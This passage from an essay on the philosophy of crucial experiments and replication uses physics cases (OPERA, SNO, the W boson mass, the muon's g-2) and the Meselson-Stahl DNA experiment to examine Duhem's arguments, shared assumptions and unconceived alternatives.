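Blaming the fibre therefore meets Mayo's standard. It also meets Lakatos's, because it implied that the muon times would show a shift during the same years and that neutrinos timed without the fault would arrive when light would. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses with another detector at Gran Sasso and found a difference from light of 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 nanoseconds. OPERA repeated its measurement in 2012 with improved timing, and Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, give a difference of 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 nanoseconds for the new data.

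### Whether a loose cable supports holism

Mättig and Stöltzner remark that cable faults do not give defenders of holism the support they want. A holist needs cases in which scientists could save a theory by revising other beliefs and no evidence could show whether they were right. At OPERA, physicists saved relativity by blaming a connector, and they could then measure its delay. The evidence counted against one assumption and left those about the surveyed distance, the caesium clocks and the pulse shapes unchanged.

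The remark is right about holism, but OPERA still illustrates Duhem's more modest claim. In September 2011 nobody could infer from the neutrinos' early arrival which assumption had failed, and months of checks by a large collaboration had not revealed it. The physicists eventually found the fault because it was in equipment they could inspect. They cannot inspect the calculation of toponium's production rate, or an error that several simulations share, in the same way.

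Physicists also searched harder for a fault because they trusted relativity. If the connector had instead hidden a real 60-nanosecond difference, the neutrinos would have seemed to arrive on time, and OPERA would have had much less reason to measure the fibre again.

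## Repeating a test with different assumptions

OPERA's second measurement repeated the error of the first because both relied on the same badly connected fibre. A second experiment can expose an error only if the error affects its result differently. To see why, write the results of two experiments that measure the same quantity as

x₁ = true value + s + e₁

x₂ = true value + s + e₂

where s is the error from the assumptions that both experiments share, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors from the rest. The difference between the results is e₁ − e₂. It does not contain s, so the two experiments can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Averaging does not remove s either. If every experiment has an uncertainty of 3 units of its own and 4 units from shared assumptions, one result is uncertain by 5 units, the average of two by 4.5, and the average of a hundred by 4.0.

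Physicists can find shared assumptions by listing those of each experiment and estimating how far an error in each would move both results. Assumptions with different names may overlap. For example, parton distributions from different groups rest largely on the same HERA data. A single error in them can still move a Tevatron result and an LHC result by different amounts, because the colliding partons carry different shares of the proton's momentum. In *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data*, Fischer, Haller and colleagues (2026) averaged collider measurements of the weak mixing angle, which relates the strengths of the weak and electromagnetic forces. They assumed that errors in parton distributions were 25 per cent correlated between the Tevatron and the LHC, and 75 per cent between LHC data at 7,000 and 8,000 GeV. Their uncertainty of 0.00021 includes an allowance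 for error in these percentages. It would be 0.00017 if all the errors were unrelated.

Common definitions of replication do not mention shared assumptions. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes one from the biostatistician Roger Peng, in which independent investigators use independent data, analytical methods, laboratories and instruments. Experiments can meet these conditions and still compare their results with the same faulty calculation. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study of the first image of a black hole, adds Staley's requirement that methods that agree should also be able to disagree, and should do so when what they are meant to detect is absent.

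### Solar neutrinos and the Sudbury experiment

The Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, and the reactions release neutrinos. Of the three types of neutrino, the Sun produces only electron neutrinos. In the late 1960s the American chemist Raymond Davis began to count them with a tank of 615 tonnes of chlorine-based cleaning fluid, deep in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota. Now and then an electron neutrino turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon, which Davis flushed out and counted. Over about 25 years the tank yielded about one argon atom every two days. The standard model of the Sun implied about three times as many.

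Davis's prediction could have been wrong for three reasons. The detector might have missed argon atoms, the solar model might have overestimated the number of neutrinos, or the assumption that electron neutrinos never change type might have been false. Davis tested the detector by adding a known amount of ordinary argon to the tank and recovered about 95 per cent of it. The solar model was harder to test. About 76 per cent of Davis's signal should have come from a rare reaction chain that forms boron, and its rate varies roughly as the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. A centre 4.3 per cent cooler than in the model would produce a third as many of these neutrinos.

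Other groups repeated the test with different detectors. Super-Kamiokande in Japan watched a tank of ordinary water for electrons that neutrinos had struck, and registered about 46 per cent of the predicted boron neutrinos. Detectors in Italy and Russia used gallium, which responds to neutrinos of much lower energy, and registered a little over half of the predicted number. These results made it unlikely that a fault in Davis's detector explained the shortfall. But all the experimenters compared their counts with the same solar model, so repeating the test could not show whether the Sun or the neutrinos were responsible. *Neutrino Observations from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* still lists both explanations.

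The two shortfalls together suggested that the solar model was not at fault. If 46 per cent of the boron neutrinos arrived, they alone would supply 35 per cent of Davis's predicted signal, and Davis found 34 per cent in total. That left nothing for the neutrinos from beryllium, which should have contributed another 15 per cent. The Sun makes its boron from beryllium, so no ordinary change to the solar model could remove the beryllium neutrinos and keep nearly half of the boron ones. The argument works only if both detectors were accurate, so a defender of the neutrino theory could still doubt one of them.

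The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), two kilometres underground in a Canadian nickel mine, did not rely on the solar model. Its 1,000 tonnes of heavy water contained deuterium, whose nucleus is a proton bound to a neutron. About 9,500 light sensors recorded three reactions. In the charged-current reaction, a neutrino turns the neutron into a proton and releases an electron, which only electron neutrinos can do. In the neutral-current reaction, a neutrino splits the nucleus and remains a neutrino, and all three types are equally likely to do this. In elastic scattering, which Super-Kamiokande also used, a neutrino knocks an electron forward, and electron neutrinos do this about six times as often as the others.

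Let φ be the total flux of boron neutrinos at the Earth and P the fraction that arrive as electron neutrinos. The rates of the first two reactions are proportional to

charged current: φ × P × σ₁

neutral current: φ × σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how readily each reaction occurs. When physicists divide one rate by the other, φ cancels, and with it every doubt about how many neutrinos the Sun makes. If neutrinos keep their type, P is 1, and the fluxes that physicists infer from the two reactions should be equal. The table gives the fluxes that Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions*, published in 2002, in millions of neutrinos per square centimetre per second.

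| Source | Neutrinos counted | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Charged current | Electron type only | 1.76 ± 0.11 |
| Elastic scattering | All, but mainly electron type | 2.39 ± 0.27 |
| Neutral current | All types equally | 5.09 (+0.64, −0.61) |
| Solar model | All | 5.05 (+1.01, −0.81) |

Only about 35 per cent of the solar neutrinos measured at SNO arrived as electron neutrinos. The flux of the other types was 3.41 million per square centimetre per second, which is 5.3 sigma above zero. Elastic scattering provided a check, because the electron-neutrino flux of 1.76 million and the flux of the other types together imply a flux of 1.76 + 0.16 × 3.41, or about 2.3 million, for that reaction. A year earlier, SNO had only the charged-current result and compared it with Super-Kamiokande's scattering result. The difference was 3.3 sigma, and it depended on the calibration of two separate detectors.

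Poon, in *Recent Results from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory*, calls the comparison a model-independent test. The test did not depend on the solar model, but SNO's physicists still assumed that they knew the energy spectrum of boron neutrinos, the ratio σ₁/σ₂ and the number of neutrons that escaped detection or came from natural radioactivity. Without the assumption about the spectrum, the neutral-current flux in the 2002 data was 6.4 ± 1.7, too imprecise to settle much.

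The experimenters therefore changed the way they detected neutrons. They dissolved two tonnes of salt in the heavy water, because chlorine captures neutrons more readily than deuterium does and emits a more distinctive flash. This time they measured the flux without the assumption about energies and obtained 5.2 ± 0.5. For the last phase they installed counters filled with helium and obtained 5.5 ± 0.5. For an error in the efficiency of one method to explain the agreement, it would have had to recur in two different methods.

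The solar model was still needed to test for sterile neutrinos, which some theorists had proposed and which would cause none of SNO's reactions. If many electron neutrinos had become sterile, the neutral-current flux would have fallen below the solar prediction, and McDonald reports in *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results* that the two agree well. The prediction was uncertain by nearly 20 per cent, however, so a modest loss would have gone unnoticed. In December 2002 the KamLAND detector in Japan added a test that did not involve the Sun. It registered 61 per cent of the expected antineutrinos from nuclear reactors, most of them roughly 180 kilometres away. Davis and the solar modellers had both been right, and the error was in the theory of neutrinos.

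### The mass of the W boson

The Standard Model predicts the mass of the W boson from other quantities that physicists have measured precisely. Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, give the prediction as 80,357 ± 6 MeV. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration published a measurement of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, using all the data from its experiment at the Tevatron. That is almost seven sigma above the prediction, and a heavy unknown particle could have caused the difference. The table lists the best measurement from each experiment, with LEP's four experiments combined.

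| Experiment | Beams | Collision energy (GeV) | Mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP | Electrons and positrons | 161–209 | 80,376 ± 33 |
| D0 | Protons and antiprotons | 1,960 | 80,383 ± 23 |
| CDF (2022) | Protons and antiprotons | 1,960 | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
| ATLAS | Protons | 7,000 | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| LHCb | Protons | 13,000 | 80,354 ± 32 |
| CMS | Protons | 13,000 | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |

At the Tevatron and the LHC, physicists infer the W boson's mass from its decays into a neutrino and an electron or muon. Each particle carries energy equal to about half the W's mass, so the distribution of the muon's momentum perpendicular to the beam peaks near 40 GeV. Physicists simulate this distribution for many possible masses and choose the mass that fits the data best. To measure the mass to within 10 MeV, they need to know the muon's momentum to within about 5 MeV, or roughly one part in 10,000.

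CDF and the LHC experiments differ in several assumptions. The LHC has no antiproton beam, so the antiquark that helps form a W has to come from the short-lived quark pairs inside a proton. An error in the parton distributions therefore affects the LHC and CDF results differently. CDF fitted the sideways momentum of the electron or muon, that of the neutrino, and a combination of the two. At CMS, about 25 other collisions occur in the same crossing and blur the measurement of the neutrino's momentum, so CMS relied on the muon alone.

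CDF and CMS also model the W's own sideways momentum differently. This momentum affects the muon's, and it can't be measured precisely because the neutrino escapes. CDF and most other hadron-collider experiments adjusted their model of it to match measured Z bosons and assumed that the W behaves correspondingly. According to *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), CMS instead let the fit determine the W's sideways momentum from 117 million W candidates. To test this method, its physicists treated one of the two muons in each Z decay as an undetected neutrino and recovered the Z mass that LEP had measured. An alternative fit with looser assumptions about the direction of the W's spin gave a consistent result.

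All the experiments rely on the same strong-force calculations and on much of the same data for the parton distributions. CDF and CMS calibrate muon momentum with the J/ψ, but this overlap is harmless because earlier experiments measured the J/ψ's mass very precisely. *Sensitivity of W-boson measurements to low-mass right-handed neutrinos* (2025) points to another shared assumption, that the W is produced and decays exactly as the Standard Model predicts. If some W bosons decayed into a hypothetical neutrino with the opposite spin direction, the Tevatron analyses would give too high a mass. LEP's result depends least on these assumptions, because electrons and positrons contain no partons and physicists knew the energy of the beams. But its uncertainty is 33 MeV, so it differs from CDF's value by only 1.7 sigma.

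A working group with members from the hadron-collider experiments recalculated each measurement of the W boson's mass with the same theory and the same parton distributions, then left out one measurement at a time (Amoroso, Andari and colleagues, 2023, *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*). The probability that the measurements would scatter so widely by chance was 0.5 per cent with all of them included and 91 per cent without CDF. The comparison did not use the Standard Model's prediction, so the group did not single out CDF for disagreeing with the theory under test.

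The group updated the combination in May 2026 with the CMS result and a refined ATLAS analysis. The probability is now 0.06 per cent with CDF and 96.9 per cent without it. The official average, which excludes CDF, is 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV and agrees with the prediction. Fischer and colleagues give CDF's value as 80,432 ± 16 MeV after adjustment to the common parton distributions, which allow for more error than the set CDF used. The adjusted value is about 4.4 sigma from the prediction, down from almost seven, and almost four sigma from the other measurements.

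Instead of leaving CDF out, one can keep every measurement and enlarge the uncertainty until the scatter looks normal. *Electroweak precision tests* (2025) discusses this method, which is the usual rule of the Particle Data Group, the publisher of the field's standard averages. If CDF's adjusted value and the average of the others are treated as two unrelated measurements, their weighted mean is 80,376 ± 7 MeV, and the rule widens the uncertainty to about 27 MeV. This removes the conflict with the Standard Model, but it also loses most of the precision that CMS and ATLAS achieved, and a value between two incompatible results is probably not the true one. Grünewald and colleagues apply the rule to the W's width, where three results disagree mildly, but not to its mass.

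Excluding CDF is the better choice for an average, since five results from three colliders agree closely, but it does not explain the disagreement. Nobody has found a fault in CDF's measurement like OPERA's loose fibre. CDF's measurement of the Z mass agrees with LEP's, although this does not test how well CDF modelled the production of W bosons. CDF's newer result also differs from its earlier one, which used a quarter of the data and gave 80,387 ± 19 MeV, or 80,400.5 MeV after improvements in tracking and parton distributions. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) traces the remaining 33 MeV difference mainly to the muon decays, and suggests that only new measurements or an independent reanalysis of CDF's data might resolve the disagreement.

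LHCb has tried a method that would make later comparisons easier. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes how the collaboration published the muon's momentum distribution, corrected for detector effects, and then extracted the mass from it. Physicists can repeat the second step whenever the theory improves, without redoing the first. The demonstration used two weeks of data from 2017 and does not replace LHCb's main result.

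### The magnetism of the muon

In 2025 physicists resolved a long-standing conflict between the measured and calculated values of the muon's g-factor, without any large change in the measurement. A muon alone in empty space would have a g-factor of exactly 2. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around it raise the value slightly, and physicists measure the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Every kind of particle contributes, including any not yet discovered, so a difference between the measured and calculated values could reveal a new one.

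In the experiment at Fermilab, muons circulate in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. Each muon is a small magnet, and its axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. The extra rate of turning is

ω = a × eB / m

where B is the magnetic field, and e and m are the muon's charge and mass. The muons decay into positrons, and the number of energetic positrons that reach the detectors rises and falls at this rate. An experiment at Brookhaven had found a value of a above the prediction. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) reported that Fermilab's first data agreed with Brookhaven and were 3.3 sigma above the prediction. Together the two experiments were 4.2 sigma above it.

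*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reported the final result in June 2025, a = 0.001165920705 with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The table gives, in units of 10⁻¹¹, the averages of both experiments and the predictions theorists had agreed on.

| | Value of a | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
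| Measurement, 2021 | 116,592,061 | 41 |
| Measurement, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |

The final measurement is 5.8 sigma above the 2020 prediction, beyond the usual threshold for a discovery, but 0.6 sigma from the 2025 prediction. Almost all of the change in the prediction came from one contribution, hadronic vacuum polarization, in which the short-lived particles are made of quarks. This contribution rose from 6,845 to 7,045 units.

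Theorists can obtain this contribution in two ways. Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues (2020), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, used measurements of how often electrons and positrons annihilate into particles made of quarks. General principles of quantum theory connect the two processes, and the main part of the contribution is

(1/4π³) ∫ K(s) σ(s) ds

where σ(s) is the measured rate at the squared collision energy s, and K(s) is a known weight that favours low energies. Pairs of pions supply roughly three quarters of the total. The other way is lattice calculation, in which theorists represent space and time as a grid of points, compute the behaviour of quarks and gluons on it, and repeat the work with finer grids to estimate the answer for continuous space. It needs a few measured particle masses but no data on electron-positron collisions.

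In 2021 the BMW collaboration published the first lattice result with an uncertainty below one per cent, which was higher than the value from electron-positron data. Other lattice groups then confirmed a part of the calculation that is easier to control. Meanwhile the electron-positron data began to conflict with each other. CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, measured more pion pairs than its predecessors, and *New precise measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) puts the disagreement between CMD-3 and the Italian experiment KLOE at more than five sigma in the most important energy region. So Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, based the new consensus on lattice results alone and did not average the electron-positron data.

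In November 2026 BABAR physicists published a second analysis of their pion data. In 2009 they had used the detector to identify each particle as a pion or a muon. In *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section*, Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds statistically, without identifying individual particles. Pions have no spin and tend to emerge at right angles to a reference direction, while muons emerge more evenly or along it, so the physicists could work out the number of each from the distribution of angles in 7.6 million events. The pion contribution rose from 5,133 ± 38 to 5,259 ± 52 units. This increase of 126 is about half the size of the entire 2021 discrepancy, although its significance is only about two sigma.

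In the energy range the experiments share, BABAR's new value is within one sigma of CMD-3's, but 4.2 sigma from KLOE's and 3.0 sigma from that of BESIII in Beijing. It is consistent with the lattice results. BABAR, KLOE and BESIII all use events in which an electron or positron first loses energy by emitting a photon, whereas CMD-3 changes the energy of its beams step by step. Since BABAR now agrees with CMD-3, the difference in technique cannot by itself explain the conflict. How analysts treat additional photons might be part of the explanation, because BABAR physicists found that a simulation program commonly used for such events predicts these photons incorrectly.

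The lattice value has therefore gained support from data that do not depend on lattice assumptions, but the electron-positron experiments still conflict with one another. In 2026, Boccaletti and colleagues published a hybrid calculation in *Nature* that combines the two methods and reduces the uncertainty in the contribution from about 0.9 per cent in the 2025 consensus to 0.48 per cent.

Subtracting the lattice prediction from the measurement leaves 38 ± 64 units for undiscovered particles. The 250 units suggested by the 2021 results are 3.3 sigma above this. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, note that the measurement is 4.3 times as precise as the prediction. If theorists matched that precision, the test would become about three times as sensitive, whereas more measurements as precise as Fermilab's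 would hardly improve it.

Physicists can also reverse the test by assuming that there are no undiscovered particles. The measured value then implies a hadronic vacuum polarization of about 7,083 ± 18 units, which agrees with the lattice calculation and differs from the 2020 value by more than five sigma. But choosing between the calculations this way and then citing the agreement as evidence against new particles would be circular, so physicists need independent grounds for the choice. One source will be MUonE, a planned CERN experiment that will determine the same contribution by scattering muons off electrons.

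The repeated measurements are less independent than one might infer from the numbers. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's magnet and its method, in which muons of a particular momentum are unaffected by the electric fields that focus the beam, though the beam and detectors were largely new. An experiment in preparation at the J-PARC laboratory in Japan will store muons differently, but its expected initial uncertainty is 400 parts per billion, about three times Fermilab's.

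### What to change in a repetition

The three cases differ in where the doubtful assumption lay. SNO's physicists could identify it beforehand, since everyone knew that the earlier counts depended on the solar model. They designed a comparison in which that assumption cancelled. For the muon, the problem lay in the prediction, so better versions of the same measurement could not have exposed it. With the prediction unchanged, greater precision would have increased the apparent discrepancy from 4.2 to 5.8 sigma. A second way of calculating the prediction helped expose the problem.

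With the W boson, nobody yet knows which assumption to suspect. ATLAS and CMS changed the beams, the energy, the detector and parts of the modelling together. This makes their agreement with each other and with LEP and D0 more convincing, because one error is unlikely to affect such different experiments equally. It also makes the disagreement with CDF hard to trace, since any of the differences could be responsible. Changing one assumption and keeping the rest is a better way to locate an error. BABAR did this when it analysed the same kind of events without identifying individual particles. An independent reanalysis of CDF's data would be a test of this kind, though not a replication by Peng's definition.

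The W and muon predictions also both rely on electron-positron data. For the W mass, theorists use the data to calculate how the strength of electromagnetism changes with energy. Fischer and colleagues found that using only CMD-3's pion data would lower the predicted mass by 1.6 MeV. That is well within the prediction's uncertainty of 6 MeV, and it would move the prediction slightly further from CDF's value.

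## Allowing for theories that nobody has proposed

The Sudbury experiment could settle the solar neutrino problem because physicists had already thought of the right explanation, that neutrinos change type. Duhem's second argument against crucial experiments concerns cases in which nobody has thought of the right explanation. It would apply even if an experimenter were certain of every assumption about the apparatus.

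### Duhem's second argument

Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, reconstructs the reasoning that Duhem attacked. For two rival theories T₁ and T₂ and an observation O, it runs:

1. Either T₁ or T₂ is true.
2. T₁ implies that O will occur.
3. T₂ implies that O will not occur.
4. O occurs.
5. Therefore T₂ is false.
6. Therefore T₁ is true.

Duhem's first argument is against step 5, since a failed prediction refutes T₂ only together with its assumptions. His second is against premise 1. In geometry, one can prove a theorem by refuting its contradictory, because one of the two must be true. Two theories in physics are rarely contradictories. After Foucault's experiment, light might still have been neither a swarm of projectiles nor a vibration in a medium, and Duhem asked, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?"

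Foucault's result counted against Newton's projectiles, but it did not show that the wave theory of 1850 was true. In 1905, a year before Duhem's book appeared, Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets. In the quantum theory that followed, detectors register light one particle at a time, wave equations give the probability of finding a particle in each place, and no ether is involved.

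The problem would disappear if physicists could list every possible theory, but they can't. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example where such a list is possible. Someone spends 10 dollars on apples at 1 dollar each and oranges at 2 dollars each. From this alone, nobody can tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. But there can't be more than five oranges, so one can write down all the combinations and eliminate them one at a time.

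The second argument affects only the last step. If light travels more slowly in water, every correct theory of light must be consistent with that. An experiment can therefore exclude theories that nobody has proposed, although it cannot show that the surviving theory is the right one.

### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Duhem pointed out that a further theory is always possible, and the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that one usually exists. As Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) set out the argument in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of a reasonable alternative that later replaced it. Scientists often reach their theories by eliminating competitors, and this method fails if the true theory is not among those they considered. By induction from past cases, present theories probably have unconceived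 alternatives too.

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin proposed that all parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, which the parent's body does not make. August Weismann later proposed such a material, but assumed that it is divided up as the body grows, so that each kind of cell keeps only the part it needs. Biologists now know that nearly all cells keep all of it, and that different kinds of cell use different parts.

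The main reply is that an idea one scientist misses may still occur to others. Francis Galton, for example, was developing the idea that Darwin missed while Darwin was still alive. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers two answers to this reply and rejects both. He adds that Stanford gives no evidence that the theories scientists accept now are likely to have alternatives that nobody has thought of. The reply has some force in particle physics, where thousands of theorists look for alternatives to the Standard Model. But most of them work within quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of the Standard Model, so they are less likely to find an alternative to that framework. When Leverrier tried to explain Mercury's orbit, he could choose among many possible planets, but nobody had considered curved space-time as an explanation.

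Chakravartty (2016) gives a different reply, that someone who believes only selected parts of a theory is arguably safe from Stanford's argument. For example, Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived after physicists abandoned the ether. The difficulty is identifying which parts will survive before the theory has been replaced.

In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl re-examine the heredity case and argue that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a hypothesis just because it explains the facts best. They want separate evidence that the proposed cause exists and can produce the effect. OPERA's physicists had something close to this when they measured the delay in the fibre. Such evidence is much harder to get for a theory about something that nobody can inspect separately.

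### Three hypotheses about copying DNA

Weber accepts Duhem's arguments only against the claim that an experiment can prove a theory by deduction. Scientists also use inductive reasoning, in which evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Weber thinks that a single experiment can support one hypothesis strongly enough to be called crucial, and illustrates this with Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl's 1957 experiment on DNA.

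In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other, each of which determines the sequence of the other. This suggested that the strands separate and the cell builds a new partner for each, so every copy has one old strand and one new one. Biologists call this semi-conservative replication. Max Delbrück doubted that the strands could untwist fast enough, and suggested a dispersive mechanism in which old and new pieces alternate along each copy. Gunther Stent proposed a conservative mechanism, in which the old molecule stays whole and the cell makes an entirely new one.

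Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, separated old material from new by its density.

1. They grew bacteria for 14 generations with a heavy form of nitrogen, which the cells built into their DNA.
2. They added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen, so that nearly all new DNA was light, and took samples over the next few generations.
3. They broke the cells open with detergent, put the contents in a caesium chloride solution and spun it at 44,770 revolutions per minute for 20 hours. This made the solution denser towards the outside, and the DNA gathered where its density matched that of the solution.
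4. They photographed the solution in ultraviolet light, which DNA absorbs, and measured the positions of the bands.

Heavy and light DNA differ in density by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, less than one per cent, but they formed separate bands. The table gives the predictions and the result.

| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | All half-heavy | Half-heavy and light in equal amounts |
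| Conservative | Heavy and light in equal amounts | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive | All half-heavy | All one-quarter heavy |
| Observed | All half-heavy | Half-heavy and light in equal amounts |

The middle band lay at 50 ± 2 per cent of the distance between the other two. When Meselson and Stahl heated the half-heavy DNA, it split into a heavy part and a light part, each with about half the original molecular weight. They concluded that each half was one continuous structure, which ruled out Delbrück's mechanism.

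They were more cautious about the other two. They wrote that their results agreed exactly with Watson and Crick's model, but that they had not shown the two halves to be single strands. DNA from salmon sperm had not split when heated, which made them wonder whether bacterial DNA had a more complex structure. Stent's mechanism could also have produced a half-heavy band if each old molecule had stayed attached, end to end, to its new copy. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller pieces with sound waves. Its density did not change, whereas old and new DNA joined end to end should have broken into separate heavy and light pieces.

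### Weber's inference to the best explanation

If elimination were the only way to learn from the experiment, it would not have supported Watson and Crick until Rolfe's test, and perhaps not even then, since, as Weber points out, a defender of Stent could have suggested chemical links that sound waves do not break. Weber makes the same complaint about Mayo's severe tests, arguing that testing never ends because someone can always name another possible error. This is unfair to Mayo, who asks only that a test be very likely to reveal the particular error in question. Still, nobody had tested for end-to-end attachment in 1958.

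Weber proposes instead that the experiment supported the hypothesis that best explained its result, by what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. The best explanation is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true, rather than the one already known to be most probable. In biology, Weber takes an explanation to be a description of a mechanism. Here the explanation must account for the pattern of bands, since all three hypotheses explained the copying of DNA in general about equally well. It has to cover the whole chain of causes that produced the bands, including the heavy nitrogen, the change of medium, the detergent, the caesium chloride and the centrifuge. Weber calls this chain the experimental mechanism, and it includes the cell's way of copying DNA.

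The mechanism produces the observed bands without any additions if that part is semi-conservative copying. If it is conservative copying, old and new molecules must also stick together, and Stent's hypothesis gives no reason why they should. Weber concludes that the bands supported semi-conservative copying together with the untested assumption that each band consisted of single DNA molecules. The assumption needs no separate proof beforehand, because it is part of the best explanation.

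Meselson and Stahl had tested other parts of the mechanism. For instance, they used mixed samples of heavy and light DNA to show that the method could separate the two. The assumption about single molecules had no such support, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that the alternative was contrived. Weber's method is a good guide to which hypothesis deserves more confidence, but the better explanation does not always exclude its rival, as with toponium and the new boson.

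### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation can only rank the hypotheses scientists have proposed. If those hypotheses are all false, the best of them is false too. His objection is Duhem's second argument applied to induction.

Weber rejects the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush's claim that the three hypotheses about DNA covered every possibility. Roush reasoned that a copy must contain all, some or none of an original strand. But a cell might, for example, destroy the original and make two new molecules, or copy DNA through an intermediate substance.

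Weber replies that earlier knowledge leaves few serious candidates. Any mechanism had to reproduce the sequence of the bases, the units that carry genetic information, and fit the double helix and what chemists knew about such molecules. The three hypotheses all met these conditions and assumed that existing DNA serves as a template. Only Watson and Crick's hypothesis also explained the bands without anything added to it.

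This reply is only as good as the earlier knowledge it depends on. Chemists had established the composition of DNA by methods unrelated to how cells copy it. In 1850, physicists could have excluded alternatives in the same way, by requiring that waves have a medium and that particles obey Newton's laws, but those conditions would have excluded the theory that physicists now accept.

A calculation in Dorling's style shows how much unproposed theories can matter. Suppose that T₁ and T₂ each start with a probability of 0.45, leaving 0.1 for all the theories that nobody has proposed. The observation has a probability of 0.9 under T₁ and 0.001 under T₂. If it has a probability of 0.1 under the unproposed theories, the probability of T₁ rises to 0.97. If it has a probability of 0.9 under them, the probability of T₁ rises only to 0.82. T₂ is practically eliminated in both cases, but the final probability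 of T₁ rests on a guess because nobody can calculate what an unproposed theory predicts.

### Baetu's criticism

Baetu (2017), in *On the Possibility of Crucial Experiments in Biology*, argues that the Meselson-Stahl experiment was not crucial because it needed further experiments to support its conclusion and did not test every possible hypothesis. The three hypotheses it compared were also not mutually exclusive. A cell could, for example, copy some of its DNA in one way and some in another, in which case evidence for one mechanism would not be evidence against the others.

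Baetu also calls the results fragile, and Weber mentions a fact that shows how fragile they could be. Meselson and Stahl did not know that the needle they used to load the samples broke the DNA into short pieces. This probably mattered, although Weber thinks it made no difference because the centrifuge sorts molecules by density and not by length. A bacterium's main DNA molecule is roughly 400 times as heavy as the pieces they measured. If it had stayed whole, it would often have been only partly copied when they took a sample between generations, with a density between heavy and half-heavy. They would then probably have seen a smear instead of two sharp bands.

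Baetu thinks the experiment mattered because it produced information about the chemistry of copying, regardless of which hypotheses biologists were comparing at the time. It was part of a larger project that "extended over a decade or more", according to a passage quoted by Mättig and Stöltzner. Calling it crucial gives one result credit for evidence that came from the whole series of experiments.

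Baetu is right that the bands alone did not settle the question, as Meselson and Stahl recognized. Weber better explains why almost all molecular biologists were persuaded before Rolfe's test, since the remaining rival needed an attachment for which there was no evidence. Meselson and Stahl's first stated finding, that the nitrogen of a DNA molecule is divided equally between two lasting halves, depended least on the list of hypotheses. Any mechanism proposed later would have to agree with it.

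### Searching without a particular theory

Particle physicists compare many more theories than the three that biologists had for DNA, but their comparisons also leave out theories that nobody has proposed. *Conjectures and Disconfirmations* (King, 2021) describes support for the Standard Model's Higgs boson as coming largely from the failure of its known rivals. King notes that theorists can build new models far more easily than experimenters can test them, and that they design the models to agree with existing data. If the physicists who measured the bending of starlight in 1919 had faced many theories of gravity, some predicting anything from 0.5 to 2 seconds of arc, many of those theories would have fit Einstein's value of 1.75.

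King also discusses the philosopher Richard Dawid's argument that the lack of good alternatives can itself support a theory. If physicists have looked for a long time and found none, there may be few to find. Stanford's historical work suggests that such searches often miss alternatives. In any case, King points out that the argument could support only the general idea that a Higgs field gives particles their mass, because the Standard Model's version has many rivals.

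Physicists can also look for departures from the Standard Model without deciding what should cause them. In a general search, they sort events by what the detector recorded, for example two jets and a muon, and compare each group with the Standard Model's prediction. CDF searched 5,036 mass distributions this way. Such a search covers many theories at once but is less sensitive to each. If each distribution counted as only one place to look, a local significance of five sigma would correspond to a global significance of about three.

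In December 2024 the CMS Collaboration reported a search of this type, *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure*. It searched the collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018 for a new particle that decays into two jets and has a mass between 1,800 and 6,000 GeV. The physicists did not specify what the jets should look like, only that they should differ from those that single quarks and gluons usually produce. They used several machine-learning methods to select unusual jets. In one, a neural network learns to tell events in a narrow mass range from events on either side. If a new particle is present in that range, the network can learn to recognize its jets without a simulation of the particle. CMS found no significant excess.

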